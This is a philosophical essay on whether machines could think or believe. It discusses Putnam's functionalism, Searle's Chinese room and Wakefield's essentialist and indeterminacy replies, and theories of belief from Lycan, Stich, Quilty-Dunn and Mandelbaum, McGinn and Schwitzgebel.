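Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, retells the argument as a debate among robots. The robots have sense organs and the science of the late 1950s, and can report that they are in "state A" without knowing anything about their own wiring. They discover that whenever a robot is in state A, its flip-flop 105 (a switch with two positions) is on. Some robots say that state A can't simply be flip-flop 105's being on, because the two phrases differ in meaning. Others reply that by this standard nobody could identify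 light with electromagnetic radiation, or water with H2O.

The sceptical robots also argue that nobody could use the sentence "state A is flip-flop 105's being on" in their language. Putnam answered that a sentence can acquire a use without any of its words changing their meaning. For example, an ancient Greek would have had no use for "I am a hundred miles away from you" before writing spread. A scientific theory can also give a sentence a use, and people can accept an identity without swapping its terms everywhere. They can accept that water is H2O and still find it odd to ask someone at dinner to pass the H2O.

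This was a defence of identifying mental states with physical ones, and Putnam did not yet claim that science would reveal what thought is. Piccinini points out that Putnam refused in the 1960 paper to say that machines think or that people are machines. Putnam compared people with Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer that move from state to state according to a fixed table, but he doubted that human mental states form a closed causal system, as a Turing machine's states do.

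In *Robots*, Putnam went on to ask whether a robot he named Oscar, who obeys the same psychological laws as people, would be conscious. He argued that the objection that Oscar only plays back his programmer's wit, like a phonograph record, ignores robots that learn. The objection that someone could reprogram Oscar fails because a brain surgeon might do the same to a person. And if people discovered that they were artefacts, they would hardly conclude that they had never been conscious. Putnam found the arguments that Oscar is conscious no more convincing. Suppose that the sensation of red accompanies brain state P1 in humans, and that its counterpart in Oscar accompanies a different physical state, P2. The sensation could be identical with P1 or with the broader state of being in either P1 or P2, and Putnam complained that nothing the identity theorists had told him would help him decide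 which.

So far this resembles the symmetry between a computational and a biological essence, but Putnam concluded that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. He imagined robots that build other robots and wonder whether those are conscious. The builders already have a full physical and psychological description of what they built, and Putnam saw no reason to suppose that they had missed a further property. A defender of premise 1 can agree that there is no further property but reply that the builders still have to find out which of the properties on their list unites the clear cases. Similarly, chemists who had listed all the properties of water would still have to learn which one explained the others.

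### Functionalism as an empirical hypothesis

By the time he published *The Nature of Mental States* in 1967, Putnam was treating the question as a matter for discovery. (According to Piccinini, he had first proposed functionalism in a 1962 lecture.) He asked whether pain is a brain state, and separated this from the question of what the concept of pain is. A person can know that she is in pain without knowing that she is in a particular brain state, but this shows only that the two concepts are different. In the same way, she can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, even though temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy.

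He then rejected the brain-state view, "not on a priori grounds" but because he found a rival hypothesis more plausible, namely that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. On this view, an organism that can feel pain has states that lead to one another, and to behaviour, with probabilities that depend on its sensory inputs. It is in pain when it receives a special kind of input, which normally signals bodily damage and which it strongly prefers to avoid.

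Putnam's evidence came from comparing species. A brain-state theorist has to find one physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. She must do the same for every other psychological state. If hunger correlates with one physical state in a mammal and a different one in an octopus, her theory fails. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological state would differ physically between species in this way, and he expected functional organisation to vary much less.

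Functionalism here is a proposal about the nature of pain that investigators could test against rivals, so premise 3 does not refute it as it would refute an analysis of the word "pain". However, the similar causes and effects of states such as thirst across species are weaker evidence for the proposal than they look. Putnam says the similarity is partly due to how we identify these states, since we wouldn't count an animal as thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink. If so, the similarity may belong to the reference-fixing description. Similarly, most samples of water are clear and drinkable because people used those features to pick them out, which is no evidence that being clear and drinkable is the essence of water. Putnam's main example was pain, and extending the hypothesis to thought would require further evidence.

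He later gave functionalism up, and Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, holds him largely responsible for its demise. In *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, from his Gifford Lectures, he still says that there are no "a priori answers" to whether Turing machines give an illuminating description of human beings, and that people can find out only by trying to simulate human intelligence. But he also points out that a simulation may prove little, because an automaton can simulate any physical system with a finite lifetime to any fixed degree of accuracy. That includes the air flowing around a slow aeroplane, which engineers do better to describe as a continuous fluid.

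## The Chinese room and Wakefield's essentialist reply

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) also thought that a simulation can prove little. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. But he went further than Putnam by claiming to know, without waiting for any research, that running a program could never be enough for a mind. His argument, the Chinese room, is the best-known attempt to reach a conclusion about machines by reflection alone.

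### The room

Searle was responding to Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he didn't, although the story never says so. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a computer has a mind just because it runs the right program.

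Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tests this view by imagining that he does the computer's work himself. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. Someone passes in a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with more rules about which shapes to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and what he hands back answers. He doesn't know this, because the rules identify the symbols only by shape. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

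He also answers questions about stories in English equally well, but there he knows what the words mean. In Chinese, he says, it is "quite obvious" that he understands nothing. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, at least not because of the program.

Searle insisted that his argument did not depend on the state of technology. In 2001 Robert Damper still dismissed the thought experiment because a program that could converse so well was science fiction. Language models have since removed that objection, but they don't affect Searle's argument, because he already assumed that the machine's answers were perfect.

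### Which step carries the weight

In his 1984 chapter *Can Computers Think?*, Searle turned the story into a short derivation. "Syntax" here means the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient by itself for a mind.

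Searle says premise 1 is true by definition, because it is part of what people mean by "program". He calls premise 2 "an obvious fact" about how minds work, since people's beliefs and desires are about things, and he calls premise 3 "a conceptual truth". A fourth premise, that brains cause minds, is a fact about how the world works, but he doesn't use it to reach this conclusion.

Premise 3 is the one most critics reject, and Searle supports it in two ways. In 1984 he says that the room only reminds people of something they knew all along. In the *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) introduces the premise as "the point that the Chinese room demonstrated", then adds that at one level it is true by definition.

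Defining programs by their syntax doesn't by itself show that syntax is insufficient for semantics. A program's specification may not mention meaning, but the formula "H2O" doesn't mention water either, and a glass of H2O is still a glass of water. Two concepts can be distinct even if everything that falls under the first also falls under the second. To show that syntax is insufficient, Searle needs a case with the right syntax and no semantics. The room is supposed to be that case, so his derivation depends on the judgment that nobody in it understands Chinese.

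A program also differs from a machine that runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* retells a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could answer that a recipe calls for flour, whereas a program can run on anything, including (in his example) old beer cans powered by windmills. That is fair, but it leads back to the same intuition. Beer cans and silicon chips that run the same program share a causal organisation, and Searle finds it obvious that this organisation isn't enough for meaning.

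### The essentialist reply

Jerome Wakefield (2003), in *The Chinese Room Argument Reconsidered*, is an unusual critic of the argument because he thinks the earlier replies to it fail. Ned Block had argued that if Searle memorised all the rules, a second system that understood Chinese would exist inside him. Jerry Fodor had argued that a man moving symbols by hand provides the wrong sort of causal chain, so he isn't really running the program. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, had suggested that Searle might understand Chinese without being aware of it. Wakefield instead offers what he calls an "essentialist" reply, which he thinks defeats the argument in the form Searle gave it.

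Wakefield begins by asking what sort of claim computationalism is. He interprets it as a scientific theory of the essential nature of intentional content, that is, of what makes a mental state be about something. It is not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "understand". The reply then runs as follows:

1. Computationalism is a theory of the essence of intentional content.
2. Theories of essence often give surprising results in non-standard cases.
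3. So an intuition about a non-standard case cannot refute such a theory.
4. The judgment that nobody in the room understands Chinese is an intuition about a non-standard case.
5. So that judgment cannot refute computationalism.

If computationalism is true, there is understanding in the room, however odd that seems. Wakefield therefore says that Searle begs the question, because using the absence of understanding as a premise already assumes that computationalism is false. If Kripke's account of water applies to content too, no system can perform the computation without having the content, however easily people seem to imagine one.

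Suppose some islanders in a hot climate know water only as a liquid. A chemist tells them that water is H2O, and shows them a block of ice and a jet of steam, which she says are also water. A critic objects: "You can stand on this block. It is obviously not water. But you say it is H2O. So being H2O is not sufficient for being water." This objection has the same form as the Chinese room argument. The critic mistakes the islanders' reference-fixing description of water, as something wet that fills a cup, for water's essence.

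The chemist doesn't have to share the critic's reaction or explain it away. She can let the ice melt, or pass a current through the meltwater and collect hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions as from seawater. Evidence from ordinary water supports her theory, and she uses that theory to classify the strange samples. A computationalist would similarly have to support their theory by explaining how ordinary people think and understand, and then accept what it implies about a man with a rule book.

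However, computationalists don't yet have evidence comparable to the chemist's. Nobody has shown that computation is what makes ordinary thoughts be about things, and there is no obvious way to turn the room into a familiar case of understanding, as melting turns ice into liquid water. So the reply removes Searle's refutation without giving a reason to believe that the room understands. There is also a sense of "water" in which ice isn't water, as when someone asks for water and gets ice cubes. "Understand" may have a similarly narrow everyday sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that Searle is only exploring facts about the English word. If so, Searle could be right about how we use the word even if computationalists are right about the kind of thing understanding is.

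Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a parallel from physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory survives because it also implies that waves from a hand-held magnet are far too slow for anyone to see. Searle resisted such comparisons because electromagnetic radiation is a physical phenomenon, and physicists can discover what it does. Symbols have no physical properties of their own, so he thinks there is nothing hidden in them to discover. But computationalists are talking about running machines, not symbols on a page, and running machines have plenty of physical properties, including the causal organisation that a program gives them.

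### How much can a theory overrule?

If theorists could dismiss every awkward case as "non-standard", no theory of the mind would ever face a counterexample. Block made a useful distinction here before Wakefield did. *The mind as the software of the brain* (Block, 1995) describes a machine that could pass a one-hour Turing test, in which a judge chats by teletype and tries to tell a computer from a person. Programmers list everything a judge could type in an hour and store one sensible reply to each possible remark, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bubbles would give. They then list everything the judge could type after each reply, and so on. If the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity, the machine might print, "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." Block says the machine has the intelligence of a jukebox, because it only looks up what the programmers wrote.

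Block thinks it doesn't matter that such a machine is far too large to build, because his target is the proposal that the *concept* of intelligence is the concept of passing the test. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute that, as one coherent married bachelor would refute the definition of "bachelor". He treats the Chinese room differently because the view that thought is symbol manipulation "is not a proposal about our everyday concept". He thinks people should accept that the room contains a second, Chinese-speaking system only if they find that view plausible on empirical grounds.

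Searle would say that some judgments are firmer than this allows. The computer scientist John McCarthy once wrote that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle answers that the study of the mind *starts* from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He has a point, because a theory about a kind has to fit most of the clear cases to be about that kind at all. A chemist can tell the islanders that ice is water, but if her theory also implied that sand was water, they would be right to doubt it.

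But the room differs from the thermostat, which is a familiar object that does nothing to suggest it has beliefs. Nobody has ever met a man who could produce perfect Chinese conversation by hand from a rule book, which would take an enormous library and a great deal of time. The room is also an excellent candidate for understanding by the ordinary test of conversation. Because the usual signs of understanding conflict with how things seem from the inside, it is the kind of case people would most want a theory to settle.

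### The room as an argument about indeterminacy

Wakefield thinks the Chinese room still poses a problem for computationalists. In the second half of his paper, he recasts it as a different argument, that computation leaves it *indeterminate* what a thought is about. If a thought's content is determinate, there is a fact about whether someone is thinking one thing or another.

Suppose, for example, that an electronic circuit's output voltage is high when both of its inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are true. If high voltage stands for "false", the same circuit computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false, and nothing in the circuit favours either reading.

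The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a more famous example in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages, and the linguist can make any of the three translations fit by adjusting how she translates other words. A program that answers questions about rabbits has the same problem, because its rules specify which symbols follow which, and those rules stay the same if someone systematically reinterprets the symbols.

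In Searle's room there is one more rival interpretation, on which the symbols aren't about restaurants or anything else. They are just shapes, and the man moves them around. Wakefield's complaint is that computationalism cannot explain the ordinary distinction between having semantic content and merely manipulating syntax. A native speaker of Chinese thinks about a hamburger, while the man in the room thinks only that this squiggle goes after that one. If both run the same program for Chinese, the program can't be what makes the difference. The argument can be laid out like this:

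1. Thoughts have determinate contents, and there is a fact about whether a person is thinking about hamburgers or only moving shapes.
2. The same computation is compatible with many assignments of content, and with none.
3. So computation alone does not determine the contents of thoughts.
4. So computation alone is not the essence of content.

The essentialist reply does not block this argument, because the argument starts from ordinary thoughts, which computationalism is supposed to explain, and doesn't depend on a verdict about whether a strange system understands. Chemistry again has a parallel. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, both have the formula C2H6O. A chemist who said that the essence of alcohol was to have this formula could not defend her theory by pointing out that science often surprises people, because the theory leaves out how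 the atoms are connected, which is what distinguishes the two substances.

Premise 1 is the most open to dispute. Wakefield calls it "arguable but plausible". Quine would have rejected it, since he concluded that there is often no fact about which of several translations is correct. Searle responded to Quine's rabbit example that it was plain from his own case that he meant rabbits and not rabbit parts, so any theory that implies otherwise must be wrong. A computationalist could say that the contents of thoughts are a little less determinate than people suppose. She might accept that there is no fact about whether someone means rabbits or rabbit stages, but she could hardly deny that thinking about a hamburger differs from thinking about nothing.

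The argument may also prove too much, since neurons don't come with labels either. Someone who says that neurobiology can make a thought be about rabbits, but computation can't, has to explain how neurobiology does it. The usual proposal is to add something outside the head, such as causal contact with real rabbits. That might distinguish a thought about rabbits from mere manipulation of shapes, but it is less clear that it would distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, since nobody can have contact with one and not the other. It would also give up the claim that the program is enough. Searle made this last point in 1980 against people who wanted to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms. He argued that they had already conceded that thought is more than symbol manipulation.

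Premise 2 of the recast argument can be established by reflection alone, since anyone can check the two readings of the circuit on paper and no experiment would change the result. Premise 1 is harder to classify. If people accept it because they reflect on their own thoughts and find it obvious what those thoughts mean, it rests on introspection, which is neither conceptual analysis nor a laboratory finding. If they accept it because psychologists can't explain what people do without attributing definite beliefs to them, it is empirical. In the first case, someone could reach the argument's conclusion by reflection alone. So the essentialist reply leaves room for some arguments from reflection, even against a scientific theory, because reflection can still show that a proposed essence fails to distinguish things that people know to be different.

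Wakefield concludes that computationalism's prospects depend on answering the objection, and that it is unclear how anyone could. Even if nobody can, it would not follow that machines can't think, because a machine might have both the program and whatever else determines content.

### The narrower claim

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he took brains to be machines that think. He also thought that an artefact with neurons sufficiently like ours could think, and in 1990 he allowed that someone might build a thinking machine from other materials, such as silicon. This might prove impossible, he wrote, "but we certainly do not know that yet." He claimed to know without investigation only that a program is not enough by itself for thought.

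Searle argued that since brains cause minds, anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains, just as a diesel engine that drives a car at seventy-five miles an hour needs at least the power output of a petrol engine that does the same. He didn't say what those powers are, leaving that to science. If Martians with green slime in their heads turned out to have mental states, the slime would have those powers too. Whether a different chemistry could produce thought is, he said, an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He expected scientists to explain mental states biologically, as they had already done for some kinds of thirst, which come from neurons firing in the hypothalamus under the influence of a peptide, angiotensin II.

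Searle's position here is close to the argument from an unknown essence of thought, which also leaves the nature of thought to investigators. His favourite comparison is with digestion, since a computer can simulate a stomach in perfect detail and still not digest a pizza. But some simulations do produce the real thing. In the 1940s Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand. Someone who follows it need not know how to play chess, but they make real moves that can beat an opponent. Searle might say that these are chess moves only because people interpret them that way. He and the computationalists disagree about whether understanding is more like digesting or more like playing chess, so the comparison with digestion can't settle their dispute.

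Wakefield's reply does apply to the narrower claim that no program is enough for intentional content. If the essence of such content is computational, then some program is enough for it, and necessarily so. Showing by reflection that no program is enough would therefore also show by reflection that the essence is not computational. Searle can't leave the essence of understanding to science and also rule out a computational essence in advance, unless he has a separate reason for doing so. The intuition about the room is not such a reason, though a successful indeterminacy argument would be.

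Searle might object that this changes the subject. He defined strong AI as the view that computers with the right program *must* be thinking, because "that is all there is to thinking", and contrasted it with the weaker suggestion that for all we know they might be. But scientists can discover necessary truths empirically, as they did when they found that water is H2O. The Chinese room is still a problem for anyone who says that the concept of understanding guarantees that a machine with the right answers understands. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt conceded in 2002 that Searle had refuted what they called "logical strong AI", the view that passing the Turing test guarantees understanding. But they defended an empirical version, the view that programmers can build a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding.

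Searle later developed another argument that would exclude computation. According to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books, computers run programs only because people build them so that people can interpret their operations that way. If so, a program exists only relative to a mind that interprets it, and explaining minds by programs would be incoherent. Computation also could not be the essence of a natural kind, since such an essence has to belong to things however people describe them. Searle had already remarked in 1984 that even the pen on his desk could count as a digital computer, with the program "Stay there."

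The pen is a weak example. A computer running a chess program would have made a different move if its opponent had, whether or not anyone interprets it, while the pen stays put whatever happens on the board. Physical facts therefore limit which programs a thing can be running. They do not always narrow the choice to one, since the same circuit can compute both "and" and "or", and to that extent Searle's later argument faces the same problem that Wakefield found in the Chinese room argument.

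## Whether "thought" and "belief" name something with a hidden essence

Wakefield's reply to Searle works only if understanding has an underlying nature for a theory to describe. The first premise of the argument from an unknown essence of thought makes a similar assumption, that "thought" names whatever underlying kind unites the clear cases of thinking. Many words don't name an underlying kind. Anything that carries people or goods about is a vehicle, whatever it is made of, so nobody expects chemists to discover what lorries, sledges and rowing boats have in common that makes them vehicles.

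In a chapter called *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich contrasts couches with diamonds. If people are shown pieces of furniture and asked which are couches, their answers are a good guide to what falls under their concept of a couch. Their answers about which gemlike stones are diamonds are a much worse guide, because the concept of a diamond "points outside itself" to facts they may not know. People's judgments about imagined machines are therefore weak evidence about what could think if "thought" is like "diamond", but may be nearly all the evidence there is if it is like "couch".

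Philosophers have argued more about whether "belief" names something with a hidden essence than about whether "thought" does. Belief can stand in for thought here, since it is hard to see how something could think about Paris without having any beliefs about it.

### Lycan on what "belief" points to

In the 1980s a few philosophers suggested that there are no beliefs or desires, just as there are no witches. These *eliminativists* took everyday talk about the mind to be a theory, *folk psychology*, which people use to explain and predict what others do. One of its platitudes is that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want, unless something else matters more to them. The eliminativists argued that if the theory turned out to be badly wrong, its central words would name nothing.

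William Lycan replied in 1988 that people could be very wrong about beliefs and still be talking about them. In a passage that Bishop and Stich's *The Flight to Reference* (1998) quotes at length, he compares "belief" with Putnam's examples of "water" and "tiger", and says that it "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expected mature psychology to reveal the kind, probably some information-bearing inner state of a sentient being, and thought it might have only a few of the properties that common sense gives to beliefs. Pérez's *Mental Concepts as Natural Kind Concepts* (2004) explores a similar hypothesis about everyday mental concepts generally.

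If Lycan is right, an armchair sceptic about machines can't rely on platitudes. Suppose that everyone agrees that only living things have beliefs. That could be one of the things that everyone has got wrong, as people once wrongly thought that whales were fish. (Lycan's own phrase "sentient being" would exclude machines that feel nothing, but he offers it as a guess about what psychologists will find.)

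Stich, writing with William Ramsey and Joseph Garon, objected that Lycan's view makes it too easy for a word to refer. Chemists once explained burning by a substance, phlogiston, that they thought burning things gave off. On Lycan's view, it is hard to see why we shouldn't say that phlogiston exists, that it is what we now call oxygen, and that those chemists were wrong about a lot of it. Since nobody wants to say that, some of what people think about a kind presumably has to be right for their word to name it. A sceptic about machine thought could then try to show that the part that has to be right about thought rules out machines.

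Hensel, in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, complains that the view makes the debate empty. When a critic shows that nothing in people's heads has some feature that beliefs are supposed to have, a defender can always answer that beliefs don't need that feature. Eventually any inner state that has content and causes things counts as a belief. By this standard, Hensel argues, even Paul Churchland, the best-known eliminativist, accepts that beliefs exist, because he thinks that brains represent the world. Hensel proposes tying the word "belief" back to the psychological laws in which it appears. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who uses Lycan's view to defend thinking machines. Allowing beliefs to differ more from what people ordinarily take them to be makes it harder to rule out that machines have them, but also makes it less important whether they do.

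### Beliefs in storage

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, give a more definite account of the hidden kind. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a particular relation to a mental representation structured roughly like a sentence. On their view, the mind literally stores these representations, in the same sense that other computational systems do.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a woman who sincerely says that white people are not superior to black people, but crosses the street to avoid someone of another race. Whether she believes what she says is unclear by ordinary judgment. They propose that she has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one, in separate stores. Her speech and conscious planning draw on the first store, and her less deliberate behaviour draws on the second. They similarly explain an inconsistency that the philosopher David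 Lewis admitted in his own beliefs. Lewis had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If he kept these beliefs in different stores and used them at different times, he could easily have missed the contradiction.

The account also makes predictions. Someone who believes that there are eight planets will agree that there are fewer than 127. Critics challenge the view that beliefs are stored sentences by asking whether she already believed this before the question came up. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that an experimenter could find out, because inferring something takes longer than retrieving it. If she stores only the belief about eight planets, she should be quicker to judge that there are eight than that there are fewer than 127. She can't find out by reflecting on the word "believe"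 which of the two beliefs she has stored. So if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about what beliefs are, competent speakers don't know the nature of belief, which gives premise 1 some support.

This sort of account supports the idea that machines could have beliefs, since computers also store structured representations. But the evidence for it comes from people, and it could show that human beliefs are stored representations without showing that this is what makes them beliefs. Piccinini similarly pointed out that computation could relate mental states without being their essence.

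### Thought without consciousness

People have been wrong before about what the concept of thought rules out. John Locke left open whether matter can think, but he was sure that nothing could think without being conscious of it. He said this made as little sense as a body that takes up space but has no parts. More than two centuries later, Sigmund Freud complained that most people with a philosophical education still found the idea of unconscious mental states absurd and thought logic alone could refute it.

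In one of Freud's examples, a hypnotist orders a man to do something at a set time after he wakes, and the man does it without remembering the order. Freud concluded that the order had stayed in the man's mind without his being conscious of it. Psychologists now routinely discuss unconscious thinking, and few philosophers would call it a contradiction.

Wakefield reads Freud's argument for unconscious mental states as essentialist. People had picked out mental states by conscious examples, but what made those examples mental was that they represented things, and unconscious brain states can represent things too. On this reading, consciousness was part of the description that fixed the reference of "thought", and Locke mistook it for part of thought's essence.

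Another reading is that people began to use "thought" more widely because it was convenient. Locke would then have been right about the word as he used it. We can't tell from the history alone which reading is correct, since people could have started talking about unconscious thought either way. But the history weakens the sceptic's position on either reading. If Freud made a discovery, then unconscious thought had seemed like a contradiction in terms only because people were wrong about thought. If the word changed, a sceptic who correctly reports what "thought" now means may be describing a usage that later speakers will drop.

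### Natural kinds without hidden structure

Colin McGinn argued in 1978 that mental states are not natural kinds in the way that water is. In his later *Kinds of Kind*, he says that mental kinds are natural, because nobody made them, but that there are several sorts of natural kind. Water, heat and light are "structural kinds", whose essence scientists discover by finding out what they consist of. Sensations are "phenomenal kinds", whose identity depends on how they appear and not on any hidden structure. The kind to which any other mental state belongs depends on its biological function and also on its causal powers. McGinn concludes that mental kinds cannot be identical with physical ones.

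McGinn makes a good case against relying on water as the only model, but a kind can lack a hidden *structure* and still have a hidden *essence*. People talked about hearts for thousands of years before William Harvey argued in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit. If hearts are hearts because of what they do, then those people used the word without knowing what made something a heart. We could be just as ignorant of the function of belief. McGinn allows that some undiscovered property may help to make mental states the kinds they are, and suggests that it might have to do with intentionality. His view is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who expects a formula for thought like H2O than for someone who only says that people have yet to find out what thought is.

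### Superficialism

Eric Schwitzgebel denies premise 1 more thoroughly in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. *Superficialism* about a property is the view that whether something has the property depends entirely on readily observed facts about it. Schwitzgebel thinks most readers are already superficialists about personality. Being an extravert is just tending to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Neuroscientists might find the brain circuits that make people outgoing, but if someone without those circuits loved parties and talked to every stranger she met, nobody would conclude that she was secretly an introvert.

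Schwitzgebel argues that having a belief depends on surface features rather than underlying structure. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste when she wears them. He counts behaviour, conscious experiences, and dispositions to draw inferences and form intentions as part of the surface, but not brain states or low-level architecture. He imagines an alien, as different from people inside as it could be, that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on the internet. It recoils in horror, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who would. Schwitzgebel thinks most people would naturally say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, but would not say so of a creature with a brain just like ours that had none of these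 dispositions.

Schwitzgebel also asks what would happen if people kept "belief" for creatures with our architecture and used "schmelief" for creatures that act, feel and reason as we do but have a different architecture. One friend, Trina, believes that a pair of dungarees is hideous, and another, Jordan, schmelieves it. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and they would use it for new acquaintances whose insides they had not examined. That word would be more useful than either "belief" or "schmelief". Schwitzgebel says that what it describes is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

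The second half of that sentence is easier to accept than the first. A word for any clear, drinkable liquid would be useful on Twin Earth too, but this doesn't show that "water" already has that meaning. The example does show that people care about beliefs because they want to know what others will do and feel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would answer that a scientific account should describe the states that cause those actions and feelings. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would be a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief, and that it would be premature to conclude from AI systems' different architecture that they lack beliefs.

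A harder case for superficialists is Block's machine, which looks up stored replies to everything an interrogator could type in an hour. If only verbal behaviour matters, the machine has beliefs during that hour, though to most people it seems to have none. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine lacks conscious experiences. Block would say that the problem is how it produces its answers, which is a fact about what lies under the surface.

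### Machines that believe, with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks that consciousness matters to belief, and he expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. In the meantime, he suggests using a second word, "belief*". A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, and the right cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, relies on it when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it, usually draws the obvious conclusions from it, and continues to do all this until it is given contrary evidence.

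In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in the correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models then probably had no belief* about this, although their answers about Paris were stable enough. Much stronger models have since replaced the one he tested, and his criteria apply to each model and each subject separately, so his verdict is little evidence about current systems.

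Schwitzgebel expects talk of belief to be almost unavoidable with robots. Suppose a nursing robot knows which drawer holds a patient's pills, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it rolls to the old drawer, says the pills are supposed to be there, and asks whether somebody moved them. Anyone watching would say it believed the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will eventually drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce. Asking whether such a robot "really" believes anything will then seem like a philosopher's quibble.

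If superficialism is true, premise 1 is false, and the argument from an unknown essence fails for belief. But this does little to help someone prove by reflection that no machine could have beliefs. If belief depends on dispositions, people have to find out what a machine would do in various situations, and the concept of belief doesn't rule out a machine that would do the right things. A superficialist who cares only about behaviour can claim to know a priori that anything with the right dispositions would have beliefs. Schwitzgebel says that, on such a view, even a being made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it could somehow behave like a person. Someone who thinks that belief has a hidden essence cannot say this, since the wooden being might lack that essence.

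Superficialism still lets reflection alone settle some cases. If belief requires dispositions to move a body around in the world, we could know by reflection that a language model that only produces text could never have beliefs, though this would not rule out beliefs in robots. On Schwitzgebel's version of superficialism, something with no conscious experience is at best a borderline believer, so a proof that machines cannot be conscious would also show that they cannot fully believe anything. The sceptic would have to supply that proof separately, because superficialism about belief does not settle what consciousness requires.

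### No agreed theory of reference

Lycan compares "belief" with "water", and Schwitzgebel compares it with "extravert". A theory of what makes a word refer to one thing and not another would help decide whether "belief" names something with a hidden essence, but Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), doubts that any such theory will give an answer.

Stich starts from how philosophers test theories of reference. Suppose that in biblical times a man really did survive for three days inside a great fish, but that the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about somebody else. Most philosophers judge that "Jonah" refers to the man the tales were originally about, even though the description fits the other man. They count this in favour of theories on which a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to its bearer. Stich infers that a theory of reference is a piece of psychology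 that describes the unspoken assumptions behind such judgments. He adds that those assumptions may not cover strange cases that don't arise in nature.

Readers can imagine a theory that seems largely correct and whose claims scientists replace, one at a time, with very different ones. At each step, readers can ask whether the theory's central word, as people used it in the original theory, still refers to anything. Stich reports that most people who try this eventually lose any clear sense of the answer, though he admits that he lacks the data to prove this. Papineau (1996) agrees, partly for other reasons, that it is indeterminate whether certain discoveries about the brain would show that there are no beliefs.

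Stich also asks why anyone should care about the answer, if there is one. Philosophers could define other relations between words and things, which he calls REFERENCE*, REFERENCE** and so on. "Belief" might refer to nothing and still REFER* to something in nearly everyone. The ordinary relation stands out only because it happens to fit people's intuitions.

Bishop and Stich later found a specific gap in Lycan's reasoning. Lycan assumes that a word refers to whatever has the right causal and historical connection to its use. He expects that some inner state has this connection to "belief", and concludes that this state is what beliefs are. The last step relies on a truism:

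x is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to x.

Nobody denies the truism, but it holds only for the relation that is reference, and Lycan has not shown that his causal relation is the one. Eliminativists, who assume that words refer by means of descriptions, rely on the same truism and have not shown that their relation is reference either. A defender of premise 1 who argues from Putnam's account of "water" to a conclusion about thought also has to show that the relation they rely on is reference.

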